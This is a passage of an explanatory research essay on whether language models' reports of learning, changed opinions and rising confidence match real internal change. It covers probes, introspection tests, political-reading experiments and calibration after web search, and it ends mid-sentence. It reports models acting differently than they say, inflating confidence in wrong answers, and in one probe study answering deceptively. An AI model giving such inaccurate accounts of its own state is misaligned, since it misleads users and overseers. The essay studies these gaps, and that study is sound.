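# Do language models' reports of having learned something track real internal change?

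## What a report of learning claims, and how it can be checked

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Companies train the best-known ones further to hold conversations, in which the models often comment on themselves. For example, they write that they are sure of an answer, or that a document has taught them a lot. A self-report is a model's statement about its own knowledge, state, behaviour or reasons. A report of learning is a self-report that states or implies that the model now knows or understands more than before. People would like to rely on such reports because asking a model what it has learned is quicker than testing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the reports track any change in the model other than the appearance of the report itself.

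Suppose someone pastes three papers on soil chemistry into a chat and asks the model to read them, and the model replies, "I understand this much better now." If a student said this, it would be a claim about the student's mind, and an exam would test it. It is less clear what the claim is about when a model makes it.

### What can change in a model

An ordinary chat doesn't change a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes learning from a prompt as adaptation without any updates to the parameters, another word for weights. A new chat opened after the soil chemistry session therefore uses exactly the same model that existed before the session's papers were provided.

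What does change is the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. They depend on the context, meaning everything the model can see when it answers, including documents and its own earlier output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the computation out. Each layer takes the activations h from the layer below and adds to them twice:

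h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from other places in the context, and a small network (MLP) transforms the result. When the context contains three papers, attention can draw on them, so the model can answer a question about soil acidity differently than it would without them, although every weight is the same.

This is closer to learning than it may sound. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that reading a context has the same effect as a small edit to the weights. In the simplest version, let a be the output of attention for the question alone, a′ its output with the papers in view, and W the first weight matrix of the network that follows. Delete the papers, add the matrix

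ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W, and the output stays identical, because (W + ΔW)a works out to Wa′. The hardware never makes this edit, and the edit differs for each piece of text the model processes. Still, it would be wrong to argue that a model with fixed weights cannot have learned anything from the papers. It can have learned something, for as long as they stay in the context.

Or perhaps only the wording of the reply changed, and nothing relevant to soil chemistry changed inside the model. It would answer every question about soil just as it would have before, but it writes that it understands more. Its activations would still differ, because any added text alters them, even a bus timetable. A difference in activations alone is therefore far too weak a test of learning.

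Anyone checking a report of learning should know whether the system that wrote it stores what it learns in its weights or outside the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that improve by keeping notes in a file outside the model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) presents an experimental system that keeps updating its own weights after release.

People usually change a finished model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Often they train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. The common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 (the shorter dimension of B and A) holds 128,000.

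In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used such adapters to write invented facts, one after another, into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions did not appear in training, and some asked about consequences, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The original model gave acceptable answers 4% of the time without the fact and 91% of the time with the fact in its prompt, which gives a floor and a ceiling for the results of training.

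The effect of training depended on the examples. After training on one sentence in two fixed formats, the model could often state the fact without being able to use it. The share of answers that at least contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question. With 24 varied examples per fact, the difference shrank to 3 or 4 points. After training on twenty facts as repeated sentences, O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases of forgetting, in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the fact's own sentence kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from training. If a model in that condition reported having learned the fact, the report would be accurate about its weights but not about any behavior a user could notice.

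### What a probe can and cannot establish

Activations come without labels, so researchers need a tool to find anything in them. The usual one is a probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Say a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry the information that a soil sample is acidic. She runs a few hundred labelled texts through the model, stores the activation vector h from one layer for each, and fits a logistic regression:

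p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the label is "acidic". Fitting sets the vector w and the number b and does not change the model. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the model's current state lies along that direction. The same method works for other labels, such as whether a statement is true. A probe applied to activations with and without the papers in context can show that the activations now contain a particular piece of the papers' content.

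A probe can also mislead. Activation vectors are long, and a classifier with thousands of adjustable numbers can sometimes fit meaningless labels. The standard safeguard is a control task, in which researchers assign the labels at random, fit the probe again, and subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. Barez and colleagues explain that this difference, called the probe's selectivity, is the result that matters. A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable, and a simple probe tests only for the latter.

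The limit that matters most for reports of learning is that information can sit in the activations without the model ever using it. Later layers may ignore it. To find out, a researcher can remove the direction that the probe found,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and let the model carry on from h̃. If its answers get worse, the information mattered. If they don't, the question stays open, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

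Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how wide the gap can be between what a probe reads from a model and what affects the model's answers. They took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations into thousands of components. They ranked these by how closely they lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. The two top-200 lists shared 22 components. Removing components on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that ranked highly only for the probe changed the probe's reading much more but flipped 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random components. This result comes from one probe in one model, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. But *Linear Representations of Hierarchical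 Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a different task. In Qwen3 14B, probing recovered relations between concepts reasonably well, but the directions it found had only weak control over the model's word predictions.

If a probe reading shifts after the model is given the three papers, their content has reached the activations. It takes a behavioural test to show whether the model can use that content.

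### Accurate, grounded, privileged

If the tests show that the model did learn some soil chemistry, its report was accurate. But a report can be accurate without depending on the fact it describes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model produces it because training taught it the phrase. A model with a different architecture, trained on the same text, would presumably produce the same phrase.

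Lindsey therefore also requires grounding, which means that the state described in the report must cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. He also requires the causal path to run inside the model. A model doesn't meet this requirement if it rereads its own fluent answer about soil and infers that it must have learned something, since any reader of the chat could make the same inference.

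A further question is whether the model has better access to its own state than an outside observer has, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can detect in themselves without watching their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a test for machines. By its definition, a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's thought experiment, an experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature, and the subject wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly announces a fever. The announcement is accurate and was caused by the fever, but it isn't introspection, because the subject learned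 of the fever from the thermometer.

Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models did no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, and no better than chance at either.

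A report of learning could work the same way. The context contains three long, expert-looking papers, and the training data contain many examples of people saying they understood something better after reading about it. Lindsey calls such material a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent. Given both, "I understand this much better now" is the obvious continuation, and a model can produce it without inspecting its internal state. The statement will often be true anyway, because models often do pick things up from documents. Barez and colleagues add that rewarding a model for helpful answers can encourage convincing but unfounded explanations.

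Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this sort of shortcut in published evidence. An earlier experiment had given models prompts that contradicted facts they had stored, such as a prompt saying that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters used each model's activations to measure how strongly it represented each belief, and asked the model to predict the measurement. This is close to asking whether the model has accepted the prompt's claim, and the models had some success. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the model's input codes for two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", without access to the prompt or any later computation. In predicting the strength of the stored belief, the classifier scored 50% where Llama 3 70B had scored 46%, and 57% where Gemma 3 27B had scored 48%, so the task did not require the models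 to examine their internal states.

Some evidence suggests that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder and colleagues count a report as introspective only if a stronger model given the first model's training data could not report the same fact. They fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did so better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. Song, Hu and Mahowald object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that one model may predict another poorly simply because the two differ, which would not be evidence of introspection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results on privileged access mixed, which seems fair. Singh and colleagues think that even privileged access would not be introspection in the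 strong sense, because a model can use an internal state without representing it as its own.

Whether a report is grounded matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust a model with soil chemistry, while that last dispute matters little. The user already knew that the model had three papers in front of it, and an ungrounded report adds nothing to that.

### Two hundred sessions

Suppose a researcher wants to check a model's reports of learning and runs 200 separate sessions. In 100 of them, the model reads an informative document about soil chemistry. In the other 100, it reads a document of the same length about the history of buttons. At the end of every session, the researcher asks the model whether it now understands soil chemistry better. The model answers yes in 90 of the 100 soil chemistry sessions.

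Answering yes in 90 of 100 informative sessions is a good result only if the model answers yes much less often in the 100 button sessions. If it answers yes in 90 of those too, the answer carries no information about which kind of document it read, because half of the 180 yeses came from each kind. If it answers yes in only 20, then 90 of the 110 yeses (82%) came from informative sessions, as did only 10 of the 90 noes.

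The button sessions are a sham condition, a comparison run that offers nothing to learn about the subject and ends with the same question. Lindsey used a similar control when he altered the activations of Claude models directly and asked whether they detected anything. The best models identified the alteration about 20% of the time. That rate would mean little without the control, 100 unaltered trials in which the models gave no false alarms.

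A model could produce even a 90-to-20 split by judging the document and ignoring itself, since a text on soil chemistry looks informative whether or not the model already knows what it says. To rule this out, the researcher needs to measure what the model knows before and after reading. Suppose she tests the model on each of the 100 informative documents before showing it the document, and for 50 of them it already answers every question correctly. In those 50 sessions the model had nothing to learn, at least nothing the exam could detect. Since it reported learning in 90 of the 100 sessions, at least 40 of those reports came from sessions with no measurable learning. The sham condition alone would have missed this, because the model did report learning more often after informative documents than after sham ones.

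The "before" exam should run in a separate session, because its questions also enter the context and could cause the change under study. This is easier with models than with students. Reading a document doesn't change a model's weights, so a researcher can start the same model twice, once with the document and once without, and neither copy has taken the exam before. She should repeat each run, since models pick their words partly at random. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so she has to keep a copy of the old ones. If a system could improve through either training or a longer context, she also needs a comparison like the one in *CLaaS* (2026), where the accumulated feedback goes into the prompt and the weights stay the same.

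The exam also needs to cover a range of questions. O'Neill and colleagues' repeated-sentence models would have passed an exam that tested only the fact. And if a model had improved at an aspect of soil chemistry that the exam leaves out, its report of having learned would look false.

Testing for privileged access requires a second model, which gets the same document and the first model's "before" answers and guesses in which sessions the first model learned something. If its guesses are as good as the first model's reports, those reports may still be accurate, and even grounded, but the user could have got the same information without asking the first model whether it had learned anything.

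## Changed opinions after reading and web research

An exam can show whether a model has learned soil chemistry, but opinions are harder to test because they have no answer key. If a model opposes the death penalty and then supports it after reading a book, the best available check is whether its choices changed along with its words. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in six models in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked each model for its opinion twice and compared the answers, but never asked whether it had learned anything or changed its mind. The comparison therefore shows the change that an accurate report would have had to mention.

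### Ask, read, ask again

The researchers first asked each model 51 political survey questions. Each question offered a choice between two statements, such as one supporting and one opposing stricter gun control.

The researchers then placed one of 14 political texts in the model's context, cut off at 80,000 words, and told the model to summarise the parts that captured its spirit. Half the texts leaned conservative, including Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and half leaned progressive, including Marx's *Capital*. In a separate research condition, the model received only a title and used Open Deep Research, LangChain's agent program that searches the web and writes a report on what it finds.

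Finally, the researchers asked the same questions again with the accumulated text still in context. They write a belief shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer and c the accumulated text. The weights stayed the same. Geng's later summary, AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), opens by describing one model as "trained" on the 80,000 words, which it had only read.

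The second measure was behaviour. The model did a task using software tools, and its choice of tool or setting implied a stance. In the immigration task, it worked at a border checkpoint and could list applications, inspect them, and approve or deny entry. The one pending application was from a French business traveller with no documents present. In the published example the model denied entry, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, classified the denial as support for stricter immigration controls. That inference is loose, since an officer with liberal views on immigration might also turn away a traveller without papers. But the researchers used the same tasks before and after the reading, so the measure can still reveal a change even if it is a poor proxy for an opinion.

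### Where actions moved more than statements

The table gives the share of statements and actions that differed between the first and the last stage, averaged over the 14 texts. All six models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

| Model | Statements changed after research | Actions changed after research | Statements changed after reading | Actions changed after reading |
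|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.6% | 14.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 23.6% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | 10.8% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.1% | 8.1% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

After web research, five of the six models changed a larger share of their actions than of their statements. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 changed only 12 of 714 answers (51 questions for each of 14 texts), but about one in ten of its actions changed. Five of the texts changed none of its answers.

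Anyone who interviewed GPT-5 after such a session would have concluded that the research hadn't changed its political views. The possible failure here is that a model changes and its statements don't show it, whereas a model that claims to have learned something from a text about buttons reports a change that didn't happen. In the AIhub summary, Geng writes that an agent can deny any change in its position while choosing differently. "Deny" goes a little beyond the experiment, in which the models only repeated their earlier answers.

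The pattern is less clear after reading, and the published figures are inconsistent. The book-by-book results for Grok 4's actions average 32.5%, but the summary table lists 23.3%. For GPT-5's statements, the book-by-book results average 10.4%, but the table lists 13.5%. In the book-by-book results, both models' actions changed at least as much as their statements.

Open argument had a different effect. Geng and colleagues also had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions, after which GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its statements and 40.6% of its actions. When only the other model did the persuading, using facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its statements and 43.3% of its actions. The researchers varied the length of this one-sided persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' statements changed early and then settled, while their actions kept changing.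 So even when a model openly changes its position, the conversation can keep affecting it after its statements stop changing.

### What asking twice would have shown

All of this assumes that the text caused the changes, but some answers would differ by chance if a model were asked twice with nothing to read in between. Geng and colleagues do not describe a control for this.

The size of the problem is easy to work out. If a model takes one of two actions with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability

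2p(1 − p)

An action that the model takes 95% of the time therefore "changes" in 9.5% of comparisons, almost exactly GPT-5's rate after research. A split of 86 to 14 gives 24%, about Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, so random variation in the models' choices could produce both rates even if the models had read nothing.

Geng cites p-values below 0.05 as evidence that the shifts are systematic. The relevant tests in the paper compare the proportion of shifted answers with zero. Because a proportion can't be negative, random flips alone would push it above zero and, with enough data, produce p-values below 0.05.

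How often models change their answers when asked the same question again depends heavily on the model and the question. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls this "spurious opinion change". Simulated survey respondents running on a Qwen model switched sides of a scale in 14.9 to 18.1% of repeated answers, against 8.1% for people surveyed ten days apart. On a Gemma model, most kinds of simulated respondent switched less often than people did. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly, at least on questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Answers to a survey item on abortion may well be that stable. It is less clear whether a simulated border officer would be equally stable over several tool calls,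 where noise would distort the comparison most.

Other studies have included the missing control. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of how stated confidence drifts in conversation, asked each question five times in fresh contexts to measure the noise, and counted only change beyond that noise as drift. *AMEL* (2026), which tests how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect later ones, ran every condition ten times. It compared a history of mostly "yes" verdicts with no history and with an evenly mixed history. The mixed history is a good sham condition because it is just as long and favours neither side. For political reading, a long book with no politics in it would serve the same purpose.

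The book-by-book results partly make up for the missing control. GPT-5's statements changed so rarely after research that random flipping in its survey answers must also be rare, unless the research suppressed it. If random flipping is rare, the 31.4% of statements that GPT-5 changed after reading *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme, almost certainly reflect a real effect. Grok 4's actions changed in 59 to 70% of cases after four of the conservative texts and in 10 to 23% after the progressive ones, a difference that random flipping would not produce.

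Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed in 23 to 33% of cases after every text it read, whether by Burke or by Bernie Sanders, and at a similar rate after research. GPT-5's actions changed about 10% of the time in both conditions. These rates hardly depend on what the model read, which is what we would expect from noise. They could also reflect a real effect of having any long political text in view, but without a control we can't tell which. The study's most striking result, that actions change while statements stay the same, therefore has the weakest support.

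The researchers also used a finer measure of opinion, a rating from 0 to 100, and scored changes so that positive numbers mean movement away from the model's initial side. Grok 4 moved 54.7 points on average after reading *The Conservative Mind*. After *Capital* it moved −0.1 points on average, although it changed 27.5% of its either/or answers. If the model had really switched sides on a quarter of the questions, the average should have risen, so many of those changes were probably on questions where the model was nearly undecided.

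### Equal totals and the same opinions

Even if a control had ruled out noise, Grok 4's 27.2% and 23.3% would not show that the same opinions changed in both its statements and its actions. The model might have changed its statements on guns and taxes and its actions on immigration and housing. If the two measures had covered the same items, the overlap could be anywhere from none to 23.3% of items, and it would be about 6% if the changes were unrelated. But the measures did not cover the same items, since the action results rest on 39 items and the statement results on 51.

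Unequal totals are more informative because they set a minimum for the mismatch between statements and actions. If 9.9% of actions changed and only 1.7% of statements did, on the same set of items, then at least 8.2% of items changed in action alone. Similar totals don't set such a minimum, but they don't show agreement either. The paper draws both conclusions, describing the behavioural changes as aligned with the stated ones in its abstract and belief and behaviour as misaligned in a results heading. Settling this would take a table showing, for each item, whether the statement changed, whether the action changed, and in which direction.

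Even a real mismatch needn't mean that a model holds one opinion for talking and another for acting. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, and model each yes-or-no choice as

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

Each choice has its own α and β, and therefore its own threshold, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for the matching action. If the belief falls from 0.65 to 0.55, the action reverses but the statement doesn't, even though both depend on the same belief.

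Smolin and Wilder found that this simple picture works well for strong models. They asked for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three areas, including deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred z from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. In the best of these models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models did considerably worse. This is good evidence that it is worth asking a strong model what it believes. However, the study covered factual questions, and the models did not read 80,000 words of persuasion between answers.

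In the same paper, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probability estimates after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. A model that is asked twice and reasons afresh each time can therefore arrive at a different opinion without any new evidence.

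A fairer test compares what a model says with what it does in each case. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one context and for a clinical decision in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probabilities, which means that the models' decisions drew on information their stated beliefs left out. The amount of this information was small for the strongest models.

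None of these comparisons examines a model's internal representations. Geng and colleagues write in one place that beliefs reflect such representations, but they leave examining them to future work in a footnote. Finding such a representation may not settle whether a model's opinion has changed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes on models' activations during games and found accurate estimates that the models did not fully use when choosing moves. The models also did not fully use estimates they had already put into words.

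In a further experiment, Geng and colleagues ranked the sentences of a text by how closely they related to each survey topic and blanked out the closest ones. Across three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text, and also 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. When it read only the relevant sentences, it changed 77 to 90%. So passages about gun control can shift Grok 4's answer on gun control, but a conservative book with most of those passages removed works as well. Grok 4 seems to adopt the general outlook of whatever is in its context more than it learns about the issue, and a model that attributed its new view to the book's arguments about guns would often be wrong.

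### The same answer with a different future

A question at the end of a session shows where an opinion stands. It doesn't show how firmly the model holds it, and Geng and colleagues note that they took their measurements immediately and don't know how long the shifts last. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied firmness in a setting simple enough to have an exact solution, a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses should expect heads next with probability

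p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose two observers start with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads. One sees one head in two tosses and the other sees twenty in forty. Both now estimate the probability at 0.5, though the second has learned much more. If the next toss is heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 0.6 and the second's to only 0.51.

Li and colleagues therefore separate the content of a belief, meaning the current prediction, from its weight, meaning the number of new observations the prediction is worth. To measure weight they added m new tosses and worked out how strongly the revised estimate depended on the old proportion of heads (a slope, a) and on the new proportion (a slope, S). The weight is

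w = m · a / S

and for the ideal observer it equals n, the number of tosses already seen.

They gave the same evidence to nine open-weight models in different forms, such as a record of 64 tosses written out one by one or a summary with only the counts. In six of the models, the researchers could find pairs of a record and a summary that had led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, and then add the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of these models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike, and only under one of two equivalent questions. Larger models were no better. Across all nine, the models weighted 64 observations as if there were between 20 and 53 of them when given a record, and between 9 and 151 when given a summary.

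Telling a model the coin's rate affects its predictions differently from showing it a record of tosses. Llama-3.1-8B shows this most clearly, because Li and colleagues could measure its prediction in two ways, by asking how many heads it expected in the next hundred tosses and by letting it continue the sequence. Between a record with 25% heads and one with 75%, the expected number of heads differed by about one, while the probability of continuing with heads differed by about 0.37. When a source merely stated the rate, changing it from 25% to 75% raised the expected number by about 50, but the probability of continuing with heads hardly changed.

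Seeing the tosses changed this model's behavior, though it didn't report a change, while hearing the rate changed only what it said. Measuring only behavior or only reports would have missed one of these effects. In larger models, reports and behavior agree more closely, and Qwen3.8-27B's estimate follows a record of tosses almost perfectly.

New evidence also changes estimates based on stated rates differently from estimates based on records. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise a stated rate at all after sixteen contrary tosses when it was asked for the expected number of heads. When it was asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, its answers gave the same statement the weight of 54 observations. Qwen3.8-27B revised a stated rate more than it revised a record with the same current estimate.

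Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of their evidence but re-estimate from the text each time they answer, so the result depends on the question and on how the text is laid out. (The smaller models also give later tosses more weight than earlier ones.) In a test that supports this proposal, the researchers let Llama-3.1-8B process a full record of 64 tosses, then blocked later positions from attending to the first 48. The weight of the record fell from 14.4 observations to 4.2, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote the counts into their own context, and 64 observations then had the weight of 58 to 67, whether presented as a full record or as a summary. Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while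 GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of its record.

Coins are very different from abortion law, and nobody can say how many observations an opinion on abortion should be worth. Still, the coin result bears directly on the research condition, in which an agent carries forward its notes on what it read and little of the original text. An agent with the book in its context and an agent with a summary could give the same final answer but respond differently to the next article they find. A fourth stage, in which the researcher adds the same counter-argument to every session and repeats the question, would show whether this happens.

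Li and colleagues distinguish three ways to define what internal state a model is in. The report notion defines the state as whatever the model reports, such as its estimate of the coin. The functional notion defines it as what the model does next and how it revises when new evidence arrives. Geng and colleagues' survey answers fit the report notion, and their tool choices cover the part of the functional notion about what the model does next, but not how it revises. Under the stricter access notion, a model must forecast its own revisions more accurately than an outsider could from reading the same text. A model that passed would have information about its opinion that the conversation doesn't show, namely how much it would take to change it. Li and colleagues did not run this test.

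## Rising confidence after a web search

A change in a model's stated confidence is a numerical report of learning. For example, a model might give its answer a 60% chance of being right before a web search and a 95% chance afterward. On factual questions, unlike political ones, researchers can compare the reported improvement with the actual improvement in accuracy.

### What a rise from 60% to 95% claims

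A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are right, so that four in five of its 80% answers are correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin b, which holds n_b answers:

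ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

An ECE of 0 means perfect agreement, and 0.25 means that stated confidence misses accuracy by 25 percentage points on average.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory, reports 55% confidence in every answer, and gets 50 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. With a search tool, it gets 70 right and reports 95% confidence in every answer, which raises its ECE to 0.25. The model did learn something, and its confidence was right to rise, but it rose by 40 points while accuracy rose by only 20. A user who acts only on answers with confidence above 90% would have acted on none of them before the search, but would act on all 100 afterwards, including 30 wrong ones.

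The Brier score, a second common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. In the example, the score worsens slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27, even though the model answers 20 more questions correctly.

### Four models with and without search

Kale (2025) ran this comparison on real models in *Look It Up*. He posted the paper in November 2025 and reran the experiments in August 2026 for a revised version. The main set has 783 factual questions about events before the models' training data ended, so a model could in principle answer them from memory. Each model answered every question twice, once without a search tool and once with the option of up to two searches, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. Whether a model chooses to search can depend on how the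 question is worded.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search | Brier without search | Brier with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

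Search made all four models more accurate but worse calibrated. Kale concludes that they become systematically overconfident once they can search. The result does not seem to depend on how the request for a confidence score is worded. On 100 of the questions, two versions of the request produced scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

The published figures do not quite support that conclusion, though. If GPT-5 had claimed complete certainty on every answer, its ECE with search would have been 0.09, but the reported figure is 0.17. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, complete certainty would have given a Brier score of 0.13, but the reported score is 0.41. Scores that bad require underconfidence on many right answers. Kale does not report average confidence, which would settle the matter.

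Another set of counts in the paper is inconsistent, which makes an error in the paper more likely than an odd pattern of confidence. Among the questions on which GPT-5 chose to search, Kale counts 418 that it had got wrong without search, but an accuracy of 75.5% allows only 192 wrong answers in the whole set. The finding that search worsens calibration may well be right, since other work supports it, but the reported effect sizes are not safe to rely on.

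### Confidence in answers that stayed wrong

An average over all questions mixes those where the search helped with those where it didn't. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked only at questions where it didn't help. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three set-ups: without tools, with instructions for using a tool, and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) to use it. They then compared the model's average confidence in its wrong answers across the three set-ups, using only the questions it got wrong in all of them. On these questions, using the tool led to no learning that a test could detect, so a rise in confidence is a false report of learning.

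Confidence rose when the model had a search tool. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, it rose from 87.9% without search to 90.1% with search and instructions, and to 94.8% with search after training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the figures were 85.9%, 91.1% and 96.7%. Training also changed the model's weights, so the comparison between no search and search with instructions is cleaner. On Natural Questions, that increase was smaller than the one from instructions to training.

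With a tool for running Python code on maths problems, confidence in wrong answers fell instead. It started at about 97% on all three maths sets, dropped to between 90 and 92% with instructions, and ended between 87 and 89% after training. That is still very high, but the fall suggests that reinforcement learning does not by itself raise confidence.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often crashes and returns an error message, so the model can detect that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns results, even when they don't answer the question. These results look like supporting evidence because they share words with the query, and searching itself can seem like careful checking.

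In an example from Kale, a model had to name the president of Mozambique in 1996 and searched for exactly that. It found a 1975 newspaper article about the country's first president, Samora Machel, and gave his name instead of the correct answer, Joaquim Chissano. Nothing in the search results indicated that the model had failed.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Search was tested on trivia and code on maths, so the type of question changed along with the tool. The model with instructions for using code also solved fewer MATH-500 problems than the one without (48.6% against 63.4%), so its lower confidence may partly reflect trouble with the tool. A better test would use a sham search that returned the same irrelevant page for every query. If confidence still rose, searching alone would be enough to raise it.

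A model can find the right page and still not learn from it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and places and let ten models search them. Each first page of results held one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and only their order changed. When the misleading document came first, GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the wrong answer 45.5 percentage points more often than when the order was reversed. With the misleading document first, it usually opened the document supporting the right answer too, but in the 193 trials where it did, it still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document.

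Although Xiao and Yu did not measure confidence, their result shows why a model's account of its search is weak evidence of learning. A model can open the correct document, truthfully report that it checked the sources, and still answer wrongly.

### A good ranking with inflated numbers

Evidence in favour of stated confidence comes from much longer searches. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's research lab, tested two open-weight models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The prompt told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find it, so they could only signal a failed search by giving a low confidence score.

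The models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but their confidence scores were far too high. When they stated a confidence below 70%, almost none of their answers were right. Above 95%, accuracy was more than double the overall average, which was about 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90 to 94%, the better of the two models got 53% right.

A model can rank its answers well and inflate all its numbers at the same time, because the two have nothing to do with each other mathematically. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in each of three groups, and 10%, 40% and 80% of them are right. It states 85%, 92% and 98%. Its ECE is 0.48, which is terrible, but the order is correct. The standard measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting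 half:

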